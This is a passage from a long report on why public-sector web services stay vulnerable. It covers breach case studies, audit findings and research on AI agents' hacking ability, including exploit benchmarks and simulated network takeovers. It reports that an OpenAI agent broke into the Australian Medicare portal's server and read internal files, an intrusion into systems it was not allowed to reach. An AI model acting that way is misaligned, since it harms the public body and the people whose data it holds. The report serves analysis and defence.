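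The best-known government breach attributed to injection hit Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. On 15 July 2019 Bulgarian news organisations received an email with 11 gigabytes of the agency's data. The agency said the intruder had accessed about 3% of the information in its databases. Its spokesman believed the intruder got in through a service for refunding value-added tax paid abroad, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria confirms cyber attack on tax agency captured personal data*. Alfajardo identifies the fault as SQL injection in *GDPR Violation Case Study*, a student paper based on Bulgarian press reports. The service had been running since 2012 with few users and, reportedly, no upgrades.

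SQL injection is the reported cause, but no published official finding confirms it. Bulgaria's data protection commission never published its penalty order, according to *Key Takeaways from the Most Significant GDPR Personal Data Breaches* (Zahariev, Gindev and colleagues, 2025). The stolen data included tax returns, health insurance premiums and records of administrative offences, which a service for foreign tax refunds would hardly need. This suggests the agency had not separated the service from the rest of its data. If so, limiting the service's database account to the data it needed would have made the theft much smaller, even with the same fault in the code.

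Published totals for the breach range from four to six million people, mainly because some leave out the dead. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Bulgaria* (2025), a law firm's survey, gives 6,074,140 individuals. Zahariev and colleagues give a confirmed figure of 4,104,786 "active" citizens, which followed early reports of more than five million. According to Alfajardo, the smaller number refers to living people, and another 1,959,598 were dead. Together, these two groups are 9,756 short of the CMS total.

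In August 2019 the commission fined the agency 5.1 million leva, about €2.6 million, for failing to secure personal data. It also ordered the agency to make twenty improvements, including tightening access to databases and replacing outdated operating systems. A court upheld the fine, but a higher court revoked it because the legal time limit had run out, without deciding whether the agency's security had been adequate. The courts also struck down parts of the order for improvements, then sent the matter back for another hearing.

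The clearest findings came from lawsuits for damages. In some of these, technical experts established that the agency had adequate written security rules but had not put them into practice. Courts awarded successful claimants up to 500 leva, about €255. One of the lawsuits reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in December 2023 that a breach does not by itself prove that an organisation's security was inadequate. However, the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. Public bodies therefore have to show what they did to protect data, and a written policy alone may not be enough.

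### Components without the latest corrections

The owner of a web service usually writes only part of its software. The operating system, the web server, the database and many smaller packages come from others. When a supplier announces a corrected version, or patch, attackers also learn what to look for in any service that still runs the old version.

Installing the patch usually fixes the problem, provided that the owner knows which components the system contains. A small package may sit several layers down inside a larger one and never appear in the contract. CISA recommends that organisations examine a product's software bill of materials, which lists its components, and apply patches as soon as possible. A legacy system may have no patch available, in which case its owner has to replace it or cut it off from the internet and from anything valuable it connects to.

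In April 2022, criminals attacked Bulgarian Posts, the national postal service, with ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. The attack interrupted mail deliveries and pension payments and compromised the personal data of 675,393 people, according to Zahariev and colleagues. Investigators concluded that the intruders had exploited vulnerabilities in the postal service's outdated systems and then encrypted the backups too, which made recovery practically impossible.

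The case fits this family only loosely. The intruders also used a tool that steals login details to get into administrators' accounts, and patching software does not invalidate stolen passwords. Up-to-date software might have kept them out or slowed them down, but the disruption lasted as long as it did more because of the backups. A copy of the data kept unreachable from the main network would have let the postal service recover even after everything else had failed.

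### Dashboards that hold more than they show

A dashboard is a page of charts that readers can filter, for example by year or county. The software may keep a detailed data set behind each chart so it can redraw the chart when someone changes a filter. A chart of gun permits by county needs only one number per county, but its data set may have a row naming each applicant. If the software also lets readers open or download the data set, they can get those names.

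The California Department of Justice exposed personal data when it published a dashboard about firearms on 27 June 2022. The department said the data covered about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons, with applications going back to about 2012. It hired a law firm to investigate. *Report of Investigative Findings and Recommendations* (Cohen, Michael and Wong, 2022) found that the exposure resulted from two errors by an analyst, who uploaded personal data that the charts did not need, against the department's rules, and then failed to block public access to it.

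The analyst had tried to block it. The software, Tableau, had separate security settings for the project, the workbook within it and the individual sheet. The analyst followed informal notes from former colleagues and denied access at the workbook level, without knowing that the sheets needed their own setting. Tableau's administrators apparently did not know that they had left those choices to the analyst. Officials reviewed drafts of the dashboard for four months and commented on its appearance and ease of use, but none of them seriously asked what data was underneath it.

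The department then took most of a night to deal with the exposure. The dashboard went up at about 12:30 p.m., and shortly after six a stranger warned the attorney general on Twitter that personal data was accessible. By then the server had crashed, because visitors trying to download the data had filled its storage with temporary files. Technicians who did not know about the warning, or were not concentrating on it, assumed the server just needed more storage and added some. Meanwhile the analyst checked the dashboard and repeatedly assured the research director that the public could see only totals. At about 9:30 p.m. a senior official had the dashboard put back online with the same data behind it, and decided that the analyst should replace the data in the morning.

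Most of the downloads came after that decision. Cohen and colleagues counted about 2,734 full or partial downloads from 507 internet addresses by the time the department took the dashboard down, shortly before noon the next day. They found no malicious intent, and blamed poor training, a lack of technical expertise and weak supervision. The analyst had uploaded a replacement data set that morning without the permit holders' details, but it still contained other confidential data that the analyst had forgotten or never noticed. That data included no names, so it could not identify anyone on its own.

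The analyst's reassurances were sincere but rested on an incomplete test, since a person can click through a dashboard without finding every function. Removing the data is safer than hiding it. If the analyst had calculated the totals first and uploaded only those, a wrong setting would have revealed only what was already on the charts. An agency also has to remove small counts before the upload, because a count of one in a small town may identify somebody.

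The same weakness has since appeared in Microsoft's Power BI. FedScoop's *A Microsoft dashboard can provide access to underlying data* (December 2026) reported that Power BI dashboards had exposed personal information at several levels of American government. The data included assessments of domestic violence victims' risk of being killed and records from a federal programme for health conditions related to the September 11 attacks. A rule against uploading personal data to a public dashboard would have worked for both Tableau and Power BI, whereas an agency that took only a rule about Tableau's sheet settings from California's case would have been no better prepared for Power BI.

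### How common the faults are

The most widely used ranking of these faults is the OWASP Top Ten, whose 2025 edition covers four of the five families fairly directly.

| Family | Nearest OWASP category | Place | Evidence in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing checks on records | Broken access control | 1 | 3.73% of tested applications, on average |
| Data left open by default | Security misconfiguration | 2 | 3.00% of tested applications |
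| Outdated components | Software supply chain failures | 3 | Fewest occurrences, but the highest average scores for ease of exploitation and for impact |
| Injection | Injection | 5 | Among the most tested categories, with the most published vulnerabilities |
| Overfull dashboards | No exact equivalent | – | – |

An application counts once in these percentages, whether it has one unguarded page or 4,000. OWASP chose this method because human testers tend to report a repeated fault once, while automated tools report every instance. The percentages therefore measure the share of applications that have a fault, but not how much data each fault exposes.

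OWASP does not rank the categories by percentage alone. It also considers how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much technical damage results, which is why weak or missing encryption came fourth with 3.80%, slightly more than the category in first place. Because tests rarely find some faults, OWASP reserves two of the ten places for categories that practitioners vote for in a survey. Outdated components won that vote by a wide margin. The categories also differ in breadth. Broken access control combines 40 types of weakness, misconfiguration 16 and supply chain failures only 5, so a small gap between two categories means little.

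OWASP ranks injection fifth, but the category combines cross-site scripting, in which a website passes one visitor's code to another visitor's browser, with SQL injection. OWASP describes cross-site scripting as frequent with low impact and SQL injection as infrequent with high impact. A public body that holds tax records should therefore worry about SQL injection more than the combined rank suggests.

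CISA also calls missing record checks common, but its advisory cites OWASP's previous ranking for the claim, so this is not independent confirmation. The advisory adds past incidents, including one in 2019 that exposed more than 800 million financial files, and explains why tests miss the fault. Some scanning tools cannot detect it, and others need special configuration and rules written for the particular service. Exploiting the fault is easier, because once a person has found it on one site, a simple program can collect the records.

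Scanners detect some families of error more easily than others. A scanner can often detect injection from a server's replies and identify an old component from its version number. It cannot detect that a column of names was never meant to be in a public data set, or determine whose record is whose. Missing access checks and dashboards that publish too much data are therefore likely to be undercounted the most in the rankings, and both can expose sensitive records to someone using only a browser.

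Evidence about governments in particular is thinner. Lojo reported in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (November 2026) that one researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws in British government code, including gaps in access control. Without knowing how much code the researcher examined, we can't calculate a flaw rate or compare it with that of private companies. The finding does show that such flaws remained even though British departments have detailed guidance on threat modelling.

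Unlike the rankings, breach announcements include the number of people affected. For example, *DC Health Agency Exposes 400,000 Beneficiary Records* (Arghire, September 2026) reported an exposure that affected nearly 400,000 people on public health insurance programmes in Washington, DC. But a breach can be announced only after somebody notices the fault. The Texas application was open for almost three years before the department noticed, and no tally of breaches would have included it until then.

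## Why public bodies leave known weaknesses in place

Public bodies leave wrong settings in place for years, even though correcting one can take minutes. Auditors in Britain and Australia have examined why.

The most detailed account is *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. It draws on GovAssure, a scheme in which departments rate their own systems and independent reviewers check the ratings. Between April 2023 and July 2024, 35 departments rated 72 systems they considered critical to their most important services, and reviewers checked 58 of them. Departments scored poorly on several basic controls, including keeping track of equipment and software, watching for intruders and planning how to respond to an attack. The Government Security Group told ministers that the risk was extremely high.

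Before 2023, departments only rated themselves. The Government Security Group used those ratings to estimate that 25% of government organisations met its minimum standards in 2022. After outsiders began checking, the auditors concluded that resilience was lower than the government had thought. The 72 systems were not a random sample, so the results don't describe the thousands of less important websites that nobody nominated.

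### Old systems

In March 2024 British departments reported at least 228 legacy systems, which their suppliers or owners can no longer maintain properly. Departments rated 63 of these red, meaning that failures or security problems were likely and would do serious damage. They had no fully funded plan for fixing 120 of the 228. GovAssure, the government's scheme for assessing cyber security, left out legacy systems because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. That made sense for the scheme, but the government ended up knowing less about these systems than about any others, even though they were the most likely to be weak.

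Maintaining old systems also uses up money that could go towards replacing them. The government estimated that nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT spending in 2019 went on keeping them running. The 2021 spending review gave departments £1.3 billion for cyber security and legacy systems, but from January 2023 some departments cut their security programmes heavily to pay for other priorities. Departments save money immediately when they postpone replacing a system that still works, and their budgets don't account for the added risk.

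The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), its response to these problems, puts legacy technology at 28% of the technology the government runs. The 63 red-rated systems are also 28% of the 228, but the two figures measure different things.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that leads Australia's cyber security, surveys federal bodies every year on eight basic security measures known as the Essential Eight. These include prompt patching, regular backups and requiring more than a password to log in. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports answers from 180 bodies, 94% of the total. Of these, 59% said that legacy technology had held back their work on the eight measures, down from 71% a year earlier. The main reasons they gave for keeping it were a lack of dedicated funding and of a viable replacement.

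Only 22% of the bodies reached Maturity Level 2, the second-highest of four levels, across all eight measures. Government policy has required Level 2 from departments and similar bodies since July 2022. The survey also includes government companies and other bodies that the policy doesn't cover, so the 22% is not quite a compliance rate. The test is also strict, because a body's overall level is that of its weakest measure. On seven of the eight measures, considered separately, at least 46% of the bodies reached Level 2.

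The trend is also hard to interpret. The share fell from 25% in 2023 to 15% in 2024, but ASD had raised the standard in between. It changed the standard again in October 2026, according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026). The bodies also assess themselves, and the British experience suggests that such assessments tend to be too favourable.

### Staff and pay

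The National Audit Office found that one in three cyber security jobs in British central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker in 2023–24. In several departments, more than half the posts in the security team were empty. Temporary workers made up 70% of the security architects in post, the specialists who design how a system's defences fit together.

Skilled people have been scarce everywhere for more than a decade, so scarcity alone doesn't explain why governments do badly. Departments blamed the salaries they can offer and the civil service's recruitment process. Headcount limits also sometimes stopped them from using their own training schemes.

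Heavy use of temporary staff also means that when they leave, the next person may not know why a system's settings are as they are. California's Department of Justice had a similar problem with its firearms dashboard, where the analyst was working from former colleagues' informal notes. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare portal, depends on staff with specialist programming skills to run many of its ageing systems, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). Only 45% of Australian government bodies gave yearly security training to staff with administrators' powers, down from 51%, although 87% trained their general workforce.

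### Suppliers and contracts

Outside companies build and run much of the software that governments use, so the person who learns of a fault may have no power to fix it. If a contract covers building a website but not maintaining it, each later fix needs a new order and a new budget.

Large suppliers can be hard to leave. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by British MPs, describes a public sector dependent on a few companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and the cloud provider AWS. A customer who can't switch suppliers has little leverage to demand a safer product. The government lists "diffuse buying power" among the causes, meaning that many public bodies negotiate separately with companies they could press much harder together. Ministers have since agreed to draw up a strategy to counter this dependence.

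A public body remains responsible for risks that sit with its suppliers, but it does not always examine them. In Australia, 70% of federal bodies had carried out a supply chain risk assessment in 2025, down from 74%. In June 2024, an attack on Synnovis, a supplier that runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, led two hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

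### Many owners and no complete list

The British government consists of about 465 separate entities with their own leaders, budgets and systems. Its 2022 cyber strategy relied on central government to set standards and on each entity to meet them. Breandán Knowlton-Hung, the civil service's deputy head of information security, said in September 2026 that this approach had failed because many entities had nobody available to do the work (Poireault, 2026, *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit*).

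Nobody can patch a server they have forgotten. In July 2024 Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to list every internet-facing system they had, including those they ran for others, and to write a plan for managing the risks. iTnews' *Gov to run "stocktake" of all internet-facing systems and services* gives the deadline as June 2025. The department would probably not have needed to order this if the bodies already had complete lists.

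ASD's scans of government websites support this. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of servers with adequate website encryption fell slightly. ASD attributes most of the fall to its improved ability to find servers, which uncovered additional poorly encrypted ones that were already online but missing from earlier statistics.

The scans also look for dormant sites, including those that nobody has updated for more than four years and those running on unsupported software. By May 2025, 93% of federal websites were actively maintained, but at a quarter of the bodies at least one site in ten was dormant. An intruder can use the server that runs an abandoned site, even if the site was for a finished programme and holds nothing of value.

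In October 2026 the British government told MPs that its financial systems could not produce yearly figures for what departments spend on digital projects, according to the UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether a public body neglected maintenance or never had the money for it.

### The duty to publish and to serve everyone

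Unlike a company, a public body often can't withdraw a report that costs too much to protect or stop serving people whose computers are out of date. Nova Scotia's leaking website existed to support a freedom-of-information law, and a benefits office has to deal with every claimant, including those with ten-year-old phones.

Governments may keep supporting outdated technology because some members of the public still use old equipment. ASD's recommended standard for government mail servers still allows two outdated versions of an encryption protocol, so that people with older systems can get through. Its standard for websites no longer allows those versions.

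Installing a patch may also mean taking a service offline, and users notice an outage at once but cannot see that a server is unpatched. ASD's head, Abigail Bradshaw, said in October 2026 that security must now take priority over availability and that the public would have to get used to frequent outages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Take action’* (2026). She was addressing organisations of every kind, but the advice is hardest to follow for those whose users have no alternative service. The case for this cause rests mostly on reasoning, since neither country's auditors counted the faults left unfixed for fear of an outage.

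### What happens when a deadline passes

Britain's 2022 strategy aimed to make the government's critical functions "significantly hardened" against attack by 2025 and the whole public sector resilient to known attacks by 2030. In 2025 the National Audit Office found that the Government Security Group had not given departments a plan for meeting these targets. The group had asked departments in April 2024 to start writing their own plans, but it had not regularly asked them about their progress. The auditors concluded that the government would miss the 2025 target, and in January 2026 the UK government conceded that it could not meet the 2030 target either.

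Services Australia listed its technology as the inventory order required, but it missed the 30 June 2025 deadline for writing a risk plan. In December 2025, ANAO found the agency "partly effective" at protecting the privacy of about 27 million people. The agency had told the auditors in November that a draft of the plan would go to its security committee the following month. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal about six months after that. Nothing published shows that the plan would have caught the fault, though the exercise was meant to identify vulnerable systems on the internet.

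The auditors had already called the agency's arrangements for handling cyber incidents "partly effective" in June 2024 too, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). In June 2026, Parliament's support department received the same verdict on its cyber security, according to Cyber Daily's *Australia’s Department of Parliamentary Services has only ‘partly effective’ cyber security stature* (2026). Audited bodies usually accept the recommendations, but an auditor cannot make them act.

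Secrecy further weakens the pressure to fix these problems. ASD names none of the bodies in its survey, because a published weakness could attract attackers. Texas's auditors withheld their detailed findings for the same reason. The British government also declined to tell MPs which departments had not yet adopted basic practices for handling data. The worry about attackers is fair, but secrecy prevents voters and journalists from telling a careful agency from a negligent one, so a minister can delay fixes without embarrassment.

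Legislation has been slow. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has been in development for more than five years, according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. In November 2026 a House of Lords committee complained that the bill still lacked necessary security standards and urged ministers to give regulators enough staff and money to enforce the rules. For its own departments, the government relies on the action plan, in which it promises "equivalent standards".

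Knowlton-Hung's experience gives reason to doubt that tougher penalties would help. In his account, people failed to act because they lacked the budget or had more urgent risks to deal with, not because they refused. A fine would also come out of the same public money as the repair. The vacancy figures partly support him, but some departments chose to move money out of their security programmes. The auditors found that senior boards often had no member with digital or cyber expertise, so some of those choices were probably ill-informed.

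### Portals that seem harmless

After the Medicare incident, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal's data had less protection because it was not sensitive. He said the data sat "behind a fence", while national secrets sit behind "a fortress" (Jha, 2026, *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*).

All the causes described so far affect low-priority sites more. When money is short, a department repairs its payment system first. When specialists are short, they work on the systems that the department has declared critical, which were also the only ones GovAssure's first round examined. In 2024–25, ASD gave high-priority bodies hands-on help with security improvements 26 times and assessed the maturity of seven. A statistics portal run by a mid-ranking agency could expect an automated scan and a quarterly report.

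This ranking is sensible but flawed, because it grades a site by the data it publishes, while an intruder who controls the server can reach whatever the server can reach. According to OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, quoted by Information Age, the agent got the Medicare portal's server to carry out instructions sent through the public report form. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records or login details, deleted data or kept a way back in.

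Each of those abilities could matter more on another server. Settings files often contain an application's database password. Program files show an intruder how the service works and where else it might be weak. Someone who can write files may be able to change what the public reads, or leave a program that lets them return. ASD warns that intruders can use an old system to get into newer ones in the same environment.

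The government has said that the portal was separate from the systems that handle Medicare claims, payments and personal information. If so, that separation did more to protect patients than the fact that the data was dull. The agent reached non-public material, including unpublished statistics, according to *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026).

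A cyberattack can badly damage even a public body that holds no state secrets. In October 2023 a criminal gang stole, encrypted or destroyed the British Library's data and shut down most of its online systems. By March 2024 the attack had cost the library £600,000 in directly attributable expenses, and a year after the attack it was still rebuilding its research services. The National Audit Office found that under-investment in technology and security had made the damage worse.

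### Are governments worse secured than companies?

Incident counts are weak evidence that governments are worse at security than companies, because each count measures something different. Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) gives the latest Australian breakdown, which shows how unclear the categories are.

| Source and period | Public share of incidents | What the figure covers |
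|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, year to August 2021 | About 310 of 777 (40%) | Potentially severe incidents aimed at any public body, including councils, hospitals and police |
| ASD, 2024–25 | 408 (33%) | Incidents that Australian government entities reported and ASD responded to |
| The Queenslander, 2025–26 | Nearly half of about 1,500 | The "public sector", undefined |
| Xinhua, 2025–26 | 576 of 1,524 (38%) | Federal government and critical infrastructure combined |

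The last two rows describe the same year and the same agency's work. Critical infrastructure includes privately owned power and telephone companies, so the federal government's share is below 38%. The figure also leaves out state governments, which ASD groups with universities, large organisations and supply chains.

Reporting habits distort the comparison even more. Australian federal bodies have to tell ASD about significant incidents, and ASD can see some of what happens on their networks. Even so, only 35% of these bodies say they report at least half of their incidents. If public bodies reported 50% of incidents and companies reported 10%, public bodies would appear to have five times as many incidents even if their security were identical. A body that monitors its systems closely also finds more incidents to report.

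Breach notices to privacy regulators are also an imperfect guide to how secure government servers are. In 2023–24 the Australian government ranked only third among sectors for breaches that must be reported by law. At Services Australia, breaches blamed on malicious or criminal attacks rose from 3 in 2019–20 to 82 in 2024–25. The agency told ANAO that most involved customers who had given their login details to someone impersonating it. Those cases harmed people, but they don't show that the agency's servers became easier to break into.

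None of these figures adjusts for size either. A tax office holds records on nearly everyone and attracts more attackers than a furniture shop, so a fair comparison would need companies with similar data and similar attackers. Much of the remaining data comes from security companies, which draw on their own customers rather than a random sample and profit when a sector looks unsafe. OWASP's error rates cover applications of all kinds, so they don't allow this comparison either.

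Individual cases don't support a clear ranking of public bodies against companies. UpGuard found open Power Apps lists at companies, including Microsoft, as well as at public bodies. In 2022 the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank suffered breaches involving identifiers issued by the Australian government, such as Medicare numbers. Companies aren't obliged to tell Services Australia when a breach exposes these identifiers.

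The premise is therefore unproven. The evidence does support the narrower claim that many public bodies fall short of their own governments' standards. Companies might do no better under the same inspection, but few publish such results. In 2025 the National Audit Office recommended that the British government start comparing its organisations with operators of critical infrastructure, which would be a fairer test than counting incidents.

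### Central help for small bodies

A small museum or regulator will never employ a full security team, so it depends on what a national agency can do for it. In Britain that agency, the Government Security Group's cyber directorate, was itself short of staff, with 32% of its posts vacant when the group set it up in November 2022. The directorate concentrated on GovAssure and coordinating responses to incidents, and made little progress on helping departments develop skills.

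In January 2026 the government announced a new Government Cyber Unit with more than £210 million of central funding. The unit is meant to offer shared services, set clearer targets and establish a cyber profession within the civil service, and most of the basic structures should be in place by April 2027. Knowlton-Hung describes a new approach in which central government builds tools that local teams want to use and issues orders only for risks that could harm everyone. His main evidence is a central scanning service that has cut the median time for fixing one class of weakness from about 50 days to eight. MacColl, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, saw more urgency than before but doubted that the measures and funding would make a difference, according to RUSI's *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

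The help had not reached everyone by June, when the Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, warned that museums and galleries were getting too little government support on cyber security (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Museums Face Cybersecurity Risks, MPs Warn*). The cyberattack on the British Library had shown what could happen to them more than two years earlier. The government has also promised that by the end of 2026 it will have a plan for a taskforce on legacy systems, but replacing those systems is still some way off.

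Australia has expanded its use of warnings, the kind of help that is easiest to scale up. ASD warned organisations of possible malicious activity more than 4,400 times in 2025–26, almost 80% more than the year before. One alert in May, about flaws in a common web hosting program, went to 340 organisations and led to more than 60 incidents being confirmed, according to Martin (2026), in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*. Sending a warning takes the agency little effort, but the recipient still needs someone who will read and understand it and who has the authority to take a server offline.

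## The argument that AI agents lower the skill needed to break in

Part of the Texas insurance department's claims system stood open for almost three years with no known misuse, and Missouri exposed teachers' Social Security numbers for about ten before a journalist noticed. Cases like these suggest that many faults do little harm because hardly anyone has the skill and patience to look for them. The argument that AI agents will remove this protection has four premises:

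1. Exploitable faults are common in public web services.
2. Most of them have gone unused because finding and exploiting them takes skill and time. Plenty of people had a motive.
3. AI agents supply the skill and time cheaply.
4. Defenders will not improve as fast as agents do.

If all four premises are true, intrusions will become more frequent, especially at sites that previously weren't worth a skilled person's time. The argument fails if any premise is false. For example, lowering the skill needed to break in makes no difference if nobody wants what a server holds.

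In early 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber security, warned that AI would lower the barrier to entry for novice criminals, hackers for hire and activists. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) puts more weight on efficiency. It says AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to let them work faster and on a larger scale.

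OWASP's tests support the claim that faults are common, but the tests weren't specific to governments. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that an NCSC official expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. The argument's two middle premises cover what agents change.

### Scanners and ready-made tools

A sceptic can object that simple attacks were already easy. For years, scanners have been able to check thousands of sites at a time for known faults, and a beginner could download tools to exploit the faults they found. If a fault still went unused, perhaps nobody with a scanner wanted the data, or the people who wanted it were afraid of prison. In that case attackers already had enough skill, and agents that supplied more would make little difference.

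The NCSC's experience gives this objection some weight. In November 2026 the agency said that intruders were using AI attack tools against organisations in several sectors, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

A scanner finds only the faults on its list. If a contractor wrote a claims portal for one small benefits office, no list would cover the portal's own faults, because nobody else runs it. Scanners are worst at recognising missing access checks and dashboards that show more data than they should, so finding these faults still took scarce skill before AI agents. A skilled person could read the pages, work out what the service was for and think of a mistake its programmer might have made. An agent can work in much the same way.

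In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 vulnerabilities in real software. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%). Commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none in the same test, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

The comparison favors the agent, since a scanner cannot use a written description. Without the descriptions, the agent's score fell to 7%, a single vulnerability, hardly better than the scanners. The experiment still showed that a program could turn a published warning into a working intrusion, which used to require a specialist. That was already a risk for any public body that takes months to install a patch.

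If a lack of skill held intruders back, intrusions should rise as agents improve. In early November 2026, officials could cite the record numbers of vulnerabilities that software companies were fixing, but experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

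The later report fits the premise but doesn't prove it, because the number of AI-assisted attacks also rises when criminals who would have attacked anyway start using AI. A rise in total intrusions, or in intrusions at sites that criminals used to ignore, would be better evidence.

The NCSC's description of the new tools is stronger evidence that they save intruders time than that they lower the skill needed. It found that, compared with people working without them, the tools are faster, search exhaustively, learn quickly from failure and are cheap to run in large numbers. It said that an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". Many intruders could have found such an API before, but few would have spent the hours needed to look for it.

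### What it costs to look

A small calculation shows why the hours matter. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that 1% of sites have an exposure and that each one is worth $500 to whoever finds it. The average site is then worth

0.01 × $500 = $5

to a searcher, so looking pays only if it costs less than $5 a site. A person whose labour costs $200 a site loses $195 each time, on average. An agent that does the same work for $2 of computing time gains $3. Over 10,000 sites, the person would spend $2 million to find exposures worth $50,000, while the agent would find them for $20,000. The sites are no weaker than before, and the searcher is no greedier.

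A scanner is cheaper than either, at perhaps a cent a site, so the sceptic is right that exposures a scanner can recognise were already worth collecting. The example applies to the exposures a scanner can't recognise, which somebody has to read and think about.

A fuller version of the sum is

gain per site = p × s × V − c − q × L,

where p is the share of sites with an exposure, s the chance that the searcher succeeds when there is one, V its value, c the cost of looking, q the chance that looking at a site leads to arrest, and L what an arrest would cost the searcher. The calculation above assumed certain success and no risk of arrest. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

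| Searcher | Expected takings | Cost of looking | Expected cost of arrest | Gain per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $5.00 | $200 | $0 | −$195.00 |
| Agent | $5.00 | $2 | $0 | +$3.00 |
| Agent, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of an arrest that would cost $100,000 | $5.00 | $2 | $5 | −$2.00 |
| Agent, when a find sells for only $100 | $1.00 | $2 | $0 | −$1.00 |
| Agent that succeeds at a quarter of the exposures | $1.25 | $2 | $0 | −$0.75 |

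A searcher who runs a 1 in 20,000 risk of arrest at each site has about a 39% chance of being arrested at least once over 10,000 sites, so a cautious person would stop. Someone in a country that won't extradite them can ignore that risk. Cheap agents therefore change the calculation most for people whom the police cannot reach.

A site such as a statistics portal holds data with little resale value, which protects it from intruders who only want money, however good agents become. Prices may also fall if many intruders sell stolen data at once. But an activist, or an intruder who wants a way into a neighbouring system, may value the portal far more than a thief does.

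The last row depends on how often agents succeed. In this example, an agent must succeed at 40% of the exposures it encounters to break even, since 0.4 × $5 is $2.

### How agents score in tests

The usual test gives an agent access to a vulnerable system, isolated from the internet, and checks whether the agent achieves a set result. *CVE-Bench* (2025) does this for web applications, using 40 vulnerabilities from the US government's public database, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. In March 2025 the best score was five of the 40 (12.5%) when agents received a description of the vulnerability and four (10%) when they did not.

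By February 2026 OpenAI was reporting 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks and the first version of the test, and auditors later found problems in how that version judged success. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but corrections are unlikely to bring 90% close to 12.5%.

CVE-Bench draws on a public database of vulnerabilities, which lists flaws in products that many customers share, such as WordPress, a program for running websites. The database wouldn't normally list a missing ownership check in one benefits office's own portal. A high score is therefore better evidence that an agent can exploit outdated components than that it can exploit mistakes in custom-built government services.

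The security companies Wiz and Irregular tested AI agents on ten scenarios based on well-known incidents, including exposed databases, wrong cloud settings and failures to verify identity. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, the agents carried out attacks quickly and at little cost when a person gave them a clearly defined target.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, tried agents on its own cloud systems. It found and fixed real misconfigurations this way, though methods that took more human work gave clearer results.

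AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or slightly less than a threefold increase each year.

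Two models then did so well that the measure stopped working properly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, the longest AISI had, on every attempt. The estimates at the top of the range are rough because there are only six of these tasks and AISI has timed only a few people on them. AISI also limited how much text each model could process, to compare them fairly, and this lowers the scores.

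To test longer operations, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to combine many steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two such ranges. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used, so each tenfold increase brought roughly the same further progress, with no sign of levelling off. An intruder can therefore get further by paying for more computing power, but the cost rises steeply, and few people would pay it for an uninteresting target.

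The newest results come from Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI planted no weak route for models to find, and it added stronger security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that, without human help, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

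GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost $50. These sums are tiny compared with the value of a company's research secrets, but far more than the $2 in the invented example. Good defences still raised the cost of breaking in, and at $168 a site nobody would search thousands of small public websites on the chance of finding something to sell.

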